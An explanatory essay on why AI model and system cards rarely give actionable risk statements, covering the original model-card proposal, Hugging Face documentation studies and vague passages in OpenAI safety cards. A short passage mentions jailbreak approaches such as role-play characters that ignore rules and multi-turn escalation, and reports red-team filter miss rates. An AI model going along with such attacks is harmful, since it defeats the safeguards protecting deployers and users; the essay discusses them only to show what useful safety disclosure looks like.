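# Why model cards often fail to communicate actionable risks

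## Model cards and what makes a risk statement actionable

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model. It covers what the model is for, how it performed in tests, where it fails and what harm it might do. Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download, hosts hundreds of thousands of these cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the card as the primary means of telling people who build with a model about its properties. The leading laboratories publish a longer document, the system card, which covers a deployed product along with its safeguards and safety tests.

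Critics complain that both documents often omit risks or describe them too vaguely for anyone to act on. Judging that complaint requires a standard for what a useful risk statement contains, and the paper that proposed the model card already contained much of that standard.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) appeared when organizations were using trained models in hiring, medicine, education and policing, with no standard way to report how well the models performed. Problems came to light only after the people affected had reported them. One of them was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT whose face commercial recognition systems failed to detect. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Other industries already had ways to report such differences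 in performance. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets on how a part behaves under different test conditions, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring clinical trials to break down their results by groups such as age, race and gender.

The proposal was a record of one to two pages, in nine parts:

| Part | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type, the license, a contact address |
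| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that may change performance |
| Metrics | The measures chosen, the decision thresholds, the method for estimating uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same where possible; otherwise basic facts such as the mix of groups in the data |
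| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, mitigations, risks and harms |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and further advice on use |

Most of this is record-keeping, but the quantitative analysis is more demanding. A single accuracy figure can hide a group for whom the model works badly, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each group and for combinations such as older women, with confidence intervals where possible. They also wanted results for different physical conditions, because a face detector may lose accuracy with a different camera or in low light.

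Mitchell and colleagues' worked example was a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. They split the results by age and gender and reported four error rates. A much larger share of the model's "smiling" verdicts were wrong for older men than for the other groups. The model also missed a larger share of men's real smiles than women's. Based on these figures, they suggested that the model might suit an application that picks fun moments out of an album, where finding a smile matters more than confirming that there isn't one, and that further training on pictures of older men might even out the errors. They also noted that the test data had no labels for race or skin type, so they could not rule out errors related to either.

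"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two prompts that bear directly on risk. Under ethical considerations, developers should try to identify who might be harmed, and how likely and how severe the harm would be. If they cannot, they should record that they considered the question and that the answer remains unknown. The out-of-scope prompt was inspired by warning labels on food and toys, and one of its sample entries, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one), gives readers a specific restriction they can follow.

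### From one model to a whole system

A smile detector does one thing. Its developer can list the ways it goes wrong and cross them with a handful of groups. A general-purpose language model writes code, translates, and answers questions about medicine and law, and no developer can finish the list of intended uses, let alone test each one on each group. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, argue that model cards suit such systems poorly because the uses nobody planned for are a critical part of the worry. (Both work at Credo AI, a vendor in AI governance, and were proposing a format of their own.)

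Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) note in *EvalCards* that the original guidance does not tell developers to tie each capability they report to a particular benchmark, scoring method and style of prompt. This matters for language models because their scores can shift considerably with the wording of the prompt or the number of solved examples in it. The template also has a heading for ethics but no dedicated place for safety tests, which hardly existed in their present form in 2018. Developers still used it for language models, including OpenAI, which published a model card with the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 "to give people a sense of the issues inherent to language models", a much looser aim than reporting error rates.

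Meanwhile, products had stopped being single models. In February 2022, Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed the system card for such products in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. The ranking of a social media feed at Meta depends on several models that use one another's outputs, on ordinary software and on human reviewers. A card for any one of those models would not explain why a post appeared at the top. Their system card opens with a diagram of the parts, links to a model card for each model, and traces a sample input through the system step by step.

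OpenAI adopted the name "system card" but changed the contents. A footnote in its *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, credits both earlier formats and explains that "system" includes usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The document doesn't walk through how the system works and is mostly about safety. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, explored twelve areas of risk ranging from false statements to weapons, and compared an early version of the model with the one it launched. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, likewise covers the chatbot's refusals and the prompt filters as well as the image model.

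The difference between model cards and system cards matters in practice. In 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. Mythos has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. A card that covered only the model would be identical for both, even though their risks differ. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car, and complain that most system cards still concentrate on the model. They note that if a company connects an assistant to its own files, the danger may come more from who has permission to read which files than from the model.

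A document's label doesn't reliably show whether it is a model card or a system card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page follows the distinction, with a model card for a single-purpose classifier and a system card for GPT-6 Cyber. Google, however, uses "model card" for its Gemini documents, and Microsoft's Transparency Notes serve as system cards under another name. System cards have changed more visibly in length, growing so far beyond the original one or two pages that Anthropic (2026) publishes separate summaries of its own.

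### Who reads a card

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of model card reader, including people affected by a model, who might use its card to "pursue remedies". These readers want different things from a card. A developer building on a model must choose which safeguards to add. A business buyer decides whether to use the product for a given job, and at what points an employee must check the output. An end user decides many times a day whether to rely on an answer without looking it up. Regulators decide whether a product warrants an inquiry or a restriction, and researchers choose which claims to retest.

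In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) recommend that AI companies adopt the concept of materiality from financial reporting. Information is "material" if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Their article promotes disclosure guidance from Partnership on AI, which employs Wallace and has Allison-Hope as a consultant, but the principle is well established in company reporting. By this standard, a longer report is not necessarily more useful, since a benchmark score may help a researcher but, as they point out, mean little to a policymaker.

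### Six elements of an actionable risk statement

A risk statement is actionable if it gives the reader:

- the failure, meaning what the model does wrong
- the conditions under which it happens, including the version and settings
- the frequency under those conditions
- the consequence, and for whom
- the evidence behind the claim
- what the reader can do about it

All of these have precedents. The 2018 template covers frequency and consequence as the likelihood and magnitude of harm. Dhar and colleagues want every score published with its benchmark, metric and prompting method, which would supply the conditions and evidence. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a log that lists each hazard with its probability for a given input and the safeguards against it.

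An invented case shows the difference. Suppose a company offers a model that summarizes contracts, and its card contains this generic disclaimer:

> The model may produce inaccurate summaries. Users should verify important information.

The sentence is true of every summarizing model ever built. Its advice is also close to useless, since a user who verifies everything important has to read the contract, and avoiding that was the point of the product. Here is the same risk with the six elements filled in:

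> Version 2.1 at default settings omitted or misstated a payment or termination deadline in 32 of 400 summaries of English-language contracts longer than 40 pages (8%; 95% confidence interval 5.7% to 11.1%). A customer who relies on the summary could miss the deadline and owe another year's fees. Two lawyers checked each summary against its contract. The contracts, prompt and scoring sheet are in the repository. Users can check every date against the original, or split the contract into parts of under ten pages, which cut the errors to 6 in 400.

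A company that runs 50 such contracts a month through the model can now expect about four bad summaries and weigh that against the cost of having someone check the dates. A company that handles only two-page leases can see that the figure does not apply to it. The developer of a contract tool has a reason to build in the splitting step. A researcher can rerun the test, and a regulator can compare any complaints about missed deadlines with the reported rate.

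A risk statement has to say both how often a failure happens and under what conditions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding one kind of invented fact in internal tests. This ranks the two models, but a lawyer or a nurse can't tell from this figure alone how often GPT-4 invents something when answering the questions they ask.

Some risks can't honestly be expressed as a rate. For example, nobody can state how often a model will help someone build a weapon, and Sherman and Eisenberg warn that risk scores without data on actual harm depend on the scorer's own weighting. A developer can still report the tests it ran. If testers made 500 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeded, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts) puts the true success rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.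 This bound holds only for attempts like the ones the testers made, and a determined attacker will look for others, so the description of the attempts matters at least as much as the number. Where the developer has tested nothing, it should still follow the 2018 advice and write that the risk is unknown.

### Omission, vagueness and unverifiability

Cards fall short of this standard in different ways, which call for different remedies.

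Omission means the card doesn't mention the risk. If the contract company's card never mentions deadlines, the reader cannot tell whether the company tested for the problem and found nothing, found something and did not report it, or never thought of it.

A risk statement is vague when it names a risk in terms nobody can use, as a generic disclaimer does. Chae and colleagues call such statements "non-operational safety claims" because they don't give a test method, the failures observed or the circumstances in which safety breaks down. A card can fill its risk section with nothing but these claims and still pass any check for missing headings.

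An unverifiable risk statement is harder to spot because it looks good. If the company keeps the contracts, the prompt and the lawyers' scoring sheet behind the rewritten contract warning private, the 8% may be accurate, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. The research institute Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed verifiability alongside transparency and reporting practices. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because attackers could use the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard. Both Procope and colleagues and Sidhpurwala and colleagues would restrict sensitive details to selected readers, which still leaves room for someone outside the company to check them. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and named third-party audits among the tools that should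 accompany it.

Fixing one of these failures can easily cause another. If a platform makes the risk section compulsory, developers with nothing prepared will paste in a disclaimer, replacing a missing statement with a vague one. If a regulator then insists on numbers, companies can supply numbers that no outsider can check.

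## How often model cards leave risks out

Omission is the easiest of these failures to count, because a program can search every card on Hugging Face for a section on risks or limitations. In the largest such count, of cards from July 2024, only about one card in fifty contained any substantive information about risk. Many of the cards counted belong to models that hardly anyone downloads, so the figure exaggerates how much a typical user is missing. Popular models have better cards, but many of these also omit risks.

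### Training details and limitations in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) counted the sections in every model card on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. The site then held 74,970 model repositories (each the page and files for one model). Only 32,111, or 43%, had a card, but those repositories accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

Developers name their sections as they like, so a search of headings alone would have missed a lot. Liang and colleagues took their categories from Hugging Face's own card template and searched both headings and text for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, marked a section as being about environmental impact. The results were lopsided:

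| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were about four times as likely to describe how they had trained a model as to describe its limitations. After adjusting for the type of model, Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 points.

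Automation may explain part of this contrast. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 had text that matched, word for word, what Hugging Face's model-building tools insert automatically. Software can also fill in training details, because the program that trains a model already has the settings. But a person has to test a contract summarizer to find out that it drops deadlines from long documents, and then add that to the card.

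Writing a detailed card need not take long. In the same study, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card was about 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. Liang and colleagues compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards stayed the same. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, possibly because the period included Thanksgiving. The experiment was small and did not separate the effect of a limitations section from that of other improvements, such as clearer instructions. Still, there was no sign in either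 batch that fuller cards drove users away.

### Empty risk sections in 2024

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) checked whether model cards had anything written under their risk headings. In July 2024 they collected the records of 765,973 model repositories, 461,181 of which had a card. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility and safety, and found at least one in 64,116 cards.

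Of these 64,116 sections, 9,668 contained substantive information about risks. In 52,983 of the other 54,448, the developer had left Hugging Face's default template unchanged, including its request for details about risks. Others only referred readers to another model's card.

| Cards in July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a risk section | 64,116 | 13.9% |
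| With substantive risk information | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With unique risk content | 2,672 | 0.6% |

The last row counts only the most downloaded card from each set of copies, because Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. But copying a risk section is sometimes reasonable. If a developer compresses someone else's model to run on a laptop, most of the original's weaknesses will carry over, so the original warnings will mostly still apply. The 2.1% is therefore a better measure of omission than the 0.6%, which is closer to a measure of how often developers write their own risk sections.

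Even the 2.1% depends on a generous definition of "substantive". The statements that Rao and colleagues collected include generic disclaimers such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". Others are much more useful, such as those about trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens or with JPEG compression artifacts in images.

Rao and colleagues also ran their analysis on the 2022 cards that Liang and colleagues had studied. They report that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. The share with substantive risk information fell far more steeply, from between 13% and 16% to 2.1%. (The 2022 figure is a range because the paper gives the number of cards with a risk section that year as both 4,546 and 5,546.) In 2022, only 367 of the risk sections lacked substantive information. By 2024, the number of cards with such information had roughly doubled, but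 the total number of cards had grown fourteenfold, and tens of thousands of the new ones contained the template's risk headings with nothing added.

Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the individual risks. They gave it definitions and examples, and asked it whether each section discussed risks and, if so, to list each risk as a short phrase starting with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". Its output agreed with their own annotations 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. That figure may be slightly high, since they had kept refining the prompt until the output matched their annotations. However, they also reviewed all the extracted risks themselves, and extraction errors could hardly change the overall picture, because 97% of the cards they counted as lacking substantive information were unfilled templates, which are easy to recognize.

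### Which risks developers mention

The 9,668 cards with substantive content contained 37,401 mentions of risks, or about four per card. Rao and colleagues sorted these into seven categories and compared them with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks that researchers and companies have described in 43 frameworks. As of January 2025, the AI Incident Database held 869 cases, mostly from news reports, in which AI systems had caused harm or failed.

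| Category | Risks in model cards | Risks in the MIT repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
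| Social, economic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Developers concentrate on bias and technical failure, which together make up more than four-fifths of the risks they mention and about half of the recorded incidents. Malicious use makes up 22% of incidents but only 4% of the risks in model cards. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for about 15% of incidents and 2.4% of the risks developers mention. Rao and colleagues found 1,493 mentions of malicious use, so even if each came from a different card, no more than about 0.3% of all cards mentioned it.

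In one incident in the database, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The closest thing to a warning that Rao and colleagues cite from a model card is a note that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". The note describes a feature but doesn't explain who might misuse the faces or how, so a company building on the model couldn't use it to decide which safeguards to add.

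Rao and colleagues suggest that developers rarely mention misuse because it depends on human behavior, which is hard to predict. A developer testing a model can see that it performs poorly on long inputs or produces biased text, but can't see what a scammer will do with it a year later. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because malicious use gets about four times as large a share of attention in the MIT repository's frameworks as it does from developers, and the people who wrote those frameworks faced the same difficulty. Many developers may also regard misuse as the responsibility of whoever deploys the model, although a deployer needs to know what kinds of misuse the model makes easy. Rao and colleagues find the neglect of privacy and security "puzzling", because those risks depend directly on a model's design and training data.

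The evidence that developers neglect misinformation is weaker. Rao and colleagues call both misinformation and malicious use blind spots, but misinformation's share of the risks in model cards is only about three percentage points below its share of incidents. In the 2022 cards, its share of the risks was three times as high.

The method also distorts the comparison. Percentages within each collection add up to 100, so a developer who writes at length about bias lowers the share of every other risk without leaving any out. Rao and colleagues counted duplicate mentions, reasoning that the same risk or harm can also recur in the other two collections. But a copied risk section adds no new evidence, unlike a report of a separate scam, so a widely copied card can have a large effect on the figures for model cards. News coverage is biased too, because a deepfake of a politician is more likely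 to be reported than a translation model that is poor at Welsh.

Errors in sorting the risks are too small to explain the gap on malicious use. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort each risk three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. When they tested this method on the MIT repository, it agreed with the human coders on 83% of the risks. It wrongly assigned 32 of the 967 risks to malicious use, an error of about three percentage points, while the gap is eighteen points.

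### Hobby projects, copies and popular models

A missing risk section matters little if nobody uses the model. Anyone can upload to Hugging Face, and many repositories are student exercises, experiments or slight variants of existing models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, has since put the share of models with under 200 downloads at 85.6%. On either figure, a count that weights every card equally mostly describes models that few people have run.

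Many of the other uploads are adaptations of existing models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 113,000 derivatives, according to Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced adaptations among 1.86 million models and found that an adapted model's card was, on average, about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30% of the adapted models had cards labeled as automatically generated.

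A short card that links to the original may be enough for a compressed copy, but not for a model that the developer has trained further. Retraining a general chatbot on medical notes changes what it does and probably how it fails, and the original card can't cover the new failures. Rao and colleagues suspect that the growing number of derived models, whose cards often reuse risk sections, caused the decline they measured between 2022 and 2024. If so, the overall figures count harmless omissions together with some serious ones.

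Popular models were more likely to have a card with a limitations section, but most still lacked one. As the first table showed, 39 of the 100 most downloaded models in 2022 had one, more than twice the overall rate. Among the top 1,000, only 22.1% did.

Cards for popular models did better in a more recent check. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what distinguishes popular models on Hugging Face, using data from February 28, 2026. They started with about 2.67 million repositories and removed recent uploads, small repositories and models with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They then read ten randomly chosen cards from the top tenth by downloads and ten from the top tenth by likes, or 18 in all because two cards were in both groups. A keyword search found a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of the 18. The card for Stable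 Diffusion v1-4, a well-known image generator, covered misuse, out-of-scope uses, limitations and bias.

Twelve out of 18 is two-thirds, but with so few cards the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 84%. The figure also probably overstates how often popular cards discuss risk, for two reasons. Wu and colleagues included sections on intended use in their count, and a developer can describe what a model is for without mentioning how it fails. Their 18 cards were also unusually thorough, with a median length of 1,038.5 words, compared with 451 for all models in the top tenth by downloads. Even in this favorable sample, a third of the cards had none of the four kinds of content, although 17 of the 18 had sample code.

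### Errors in the counts

Keyword searches miss warnings that developers put under unexpected headings such as "Notes", and they count sections that contain the right word but no useful content. Liang and colleagues report that their method assigned 89.5% of sections to a category. They take this as a sign of reliability, but the figure includes any sections it put in the wrong category.

These errors would have to be very large to overturn the main finding. Even if Rao and colleagues' search missed four out of every five cards with substantive risk information, the true share in July 2024 would be about 10% instead of 2.1%, and about nine in ten cards would still have none.

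The age of the data is a more serious problem, because Hugging Face is now nearly four times the size it was in July 2024 and documentation habits may have changed. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) provide newer figures in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. From a snapshot of 2,942,466 models, they selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, which removed most of the hobby projects. They ran a tool that turns each model's page into a machine-readable inventory of its components and documentation. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

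If these numbers are right, models with at least some users are documented about as poorly in 2026 as the whole site was in 2022. However, the tool is not reliable enough to confirm this. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which can't be right because popular cards such as Stable Diffusion's have a section on it. It also recorded a description for nearly every model, although only 211 of the descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text. The figures for limitations and safety could therefore be too low or too high.

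Differences between groups of models in the same data are probably more reliable, because the tool processed every model in the same way. Among models whose pages named both a research paper and a training dataset, 49% had technical limitations on record, compared with 7% of those that named neither. The 2022 data show a similar pattern, with the most downloaded models far more likely than others to have both a citation and a limitations section. Part of the reason may be that researchers are used to writing up the weaknesses of their work. Developers who document one thing carefully may also tend to document everything carefully.

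Small samples can also make model cards look more complete than they usually are. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analyzed 100 Hugging Face cards from a range of model types and sizes, and more than 90% reported evaluation metrics. In Liang and colleagues' count of all 32,111 cards, only 15.4% had an evaluation section. The two analyses used different definitions and looked at different years, but much of the gap probably comes from which cards they included. The 100 cards also frequently mentioned limitations, bias and safety, but rarely covered them in depth.

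## Limitations stated too vaguely to use

Chae and colleagues collected the cards of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it.) They found that 498 models had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields, so omission is a much smaller problem among these models than across the whole site. However, they report that the safety sections frequently rely on generic disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without details of testing.

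A company that puts a chatbot on its website needs to know which kinds of attack get past the model's safeguards. Some users will ask the chatbot to play a character who ignores the rules, and others will work up to a harmful request over several messages. A developer that has tested both approaches can tell the company which one to guard against. A general disclaimer applies to both, so the company can't use it to decide which one to prepare for.

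Chae and colleagues don't count these disclaimers, so the evidence on how common they are is weaker than the evidence on missing risk sections.

### Wording follows the developer

The researchers searched each card for keywords related to risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Keywords for information security appeared in 288 cards, those for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards in 256, and those for harmful bias in 183. The counts were more closely related to the developer than to the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01).

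Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) found the same house styles when assembling a sample of good cards for *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. Cards from the same organization were often so alike that the researchers kept only one per organization, which cut the sample from 176 cards to 61. A few companies could therefore improve a lot of cards. Qwen models alone make up 19.2% of Chae and colleagues' top 500.

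The result on popularity holds only within that top 500. Across the whole site in 2022, popular models were more likely than others to have a limitations section. Popularity may well separate serious releases from hobby projects without showing which serious releases have better cards.

Keyword counts also score a generic disclaimer the same as a measured failure rate, and they favor long cards. Some of the terms may appear in passages unrelated to risk. It would be surprising if half of these cards really discussed weapons, and a developer might mention chemistry only because the model did well on a chemistry exam.

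Reading the cards avoids some of these problems. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements for documenting a model, largely from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, and checked ten Hugging Face cards against them. They picked five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised and five from the models trending on the site in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results. Four of the praised cards and two of the trending ones assessed the risks of using the model, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Only one card explained what the developer had done to make the model more robust or reduce harm.

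Puhlfürß and colleagues also looked for the factors that influence a model's accuracy, which correspond to the conditions in an actionable risk statement. The 2018 template has a section for these factors, but few cards described them, and the descriptions were generally brief. Two of the earlier studies Puhlfürß and colleagues reviewed, including Gao and colleagues' analysis of how developers document ethical considerations, found that published cards often lack detail on ethics. They suspect that the original template is partly responsible, because it presented ethics as "a vague concept placed at the end of the document". Their method has the same weakness as keyword counts, because it recorded only whether each requirement was present. A card could therefore get credit for a risk assessment that nobody could use.

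### Five kinds of vague statement

Vague statements leave out different information, so they need different fixes. OpenAI documents its models more fully than most developers on Hugging Face, but its publications still contain five kinds of vague statement.

The simplest kind of vague limitation is the generic disclaimer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) warns, in its section on new safety challenges, of "heightened realism that could, absent safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes". That is true of any image generator more realistic than the last one, and OpenAI reused the sentence for Images 2.5, changing little more than the version numbers. In the sentence that follows, "strong protections" became "protections", but a reader can't tell whether the protections had weakened or only the wording had changed.

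Software that drafts cards is unlikely to fix this. Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 models, using each model's paper and other files. The generated cards were close to the human-written ones overall, but less so for caveats and recommendations.

Other statements refer to a test without giving its conditions or results. OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine pictures from Images 2.0, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged them accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI therefore added a monitor to block such pictures and tested it on 772 images. It reports only that the monitor has "comparable rates of recall and precision" to its similar systems for text. Recall is the share of dangerous images that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.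 The card doesn't give these rates for the monitor or the text systems.

The test is also unclear. OpenAI describes the 772 images as falling into the risk category. If all of them were dangerous, every alarm would be correct and precision would be 100%, even for a monitor that blocked every image. OpenAI must have included some harmless images or used a second set, but the card doesn't describe either.

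A third kind of statement gives a number that is too broad to use. OpenAI tested its image safeguards with prompts designed to break its rules and reported the share of images that were either harmless or caught by a filter:

| Images 2.0 mode | Images generated | Images that broke the rules | Missed by the filters | "Safe output" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 | 27 (3.9%) | 99.1% |
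| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 | 58 (12.5%) | 99.2% |

The two modes look equally safe in the last column, but the filters missed one in eight of the bad images in thinking mode, about three times the share in standard mode. Thinking mode makes up for this by producing fewer bad images in the first place. To its credit, OpenAI printed both figures, but it pooled every type of violation, from violence to sexual content, so the average could hide a much worse result for one type. Suppose that 60 of the 464 bad images were sexual pictures of real people and the filters missed 40 of them. The filters would then have missed 67% of those pictures and about 4% of everything else, and the table would look the same. In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI split the results by policy area.

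Developers can also pass responsibility to the user without saying enough for the user to take it on. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight model that sorts content according to a written policy. Training such a classifier "may be preferred for higher performance on more complex risks". This is more useful than a generic disclaimer because it names an alternative and indicates roughly how much data it takes. But the user still has to work out which risks count as complex and whether the gain would justify the cost of labeling.

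Making downstream developers responsible for a model's risks is reasonable if they also get the means to manage them. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes developers who build on the company's models responsible for their users, but it also lists services that detect child sexual abuse material. Many developers on Hugging Face offer less. Only 106 of the 500 models Chae and colleagues studied came with an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Alibaba has such a policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licenses don't refer to it.

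Finally, model cards can be vague about where a model came from. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or have another model grade its answers. The new model can pick up the older one's habits, including when it refuses a request. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem", because developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way. If a company trained its contract summarizer on summaries by an older model that tended to omit deadlines, a customer who knew this could test for missing deadlines first. Toma and colleagues found that it isn't always clear from the card even which model the developer adapted to make the new one.

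OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models describes the training data as "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet", along with material from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. A reader can't tell whether any of the data came from another model. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores AI developers, scored the passage zero on explaining how OpenAI acquired its data. The section on training data in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) opens in much the same way.

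Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that would require developers to name the models that influenced theirs but make safety benchmarks optional. This seems backwards for models with poorly documented parents, because knowing a parent's name helps only if somebody has tested that parent and published its failures.

None of the five OpenAI statements comes close to meeting all six elements of an actionable risk statement:

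| Statement | Failure | Conditions | Frequency | Consequence | Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more convincing deepfakes" | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| "comparable rates of recall and precision" | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| 99.2% "safe output" | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| "may be preferred for … more complex risks" | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
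| "diverse datasets" | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### A child-safety card with usable numbers

OpenAI (2026) came much closer to the standard in its November 16 card for a single-purpose model, a classifier that flags images that may show child sexual abuse. Platforms can find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already identified. A new picture has no fingerprint on file, so platforms rely on classifiers to estimate whether it shows abuse.

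Until then, platforms had to choose these classifiers with almost no information about them. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that buyers typically couldn't even find out which of two basic methods a product used. Some companies train on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which can miss abuse where the child's face is out of view or there is no explicit nudity. Without this information, safety teams set the wrong thresholds, put human reviewers in the wrong places or give up on the tool.

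OpenAI trained and tested its classifier for child sexual abuse material with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says the model card is the first for a classifier of this type. ROOST makes free safety software, including a review tool that worked with the classifier from launch. The card covers photographs and AI-generated images, and gives results by age, race and sex. It reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and notes that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video.

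*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, it would miss about 387 of Black children and between 97 and 155 of the others. If the test images resemble real ones, the signal is at least about two and a half times as likely to miss abuse images of Black children as those of children in the other groups.

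With this information, a platform could lower the score at which the classifier raises an alarm, which would catch more abuse in every group but also cause more false alarms. Or it could add a second detector. It would also know that it needs another tool for video and more human review where young children are likely to appear.

The card can also help with staffing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that, on images its users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A platform that now reviews 1,000 flags a day to find 100 abusive images might instead review 520 to find about 100. That estimate is only a starting point, because the mix of images differs between platforms.

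OpenAI's card explains why a classifier's precision can be very different in a test and on real traffic. In an invented example, a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, it raises 850 correct alarms and one false one, so its precision is 99.9%. On a platform where 100 of a million uploads show abuse, it raises 85 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision falls to about 8%. A safety team that had planned for 99.9% would have far too few reviewers.

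Early users also reported varied results, though they measured different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

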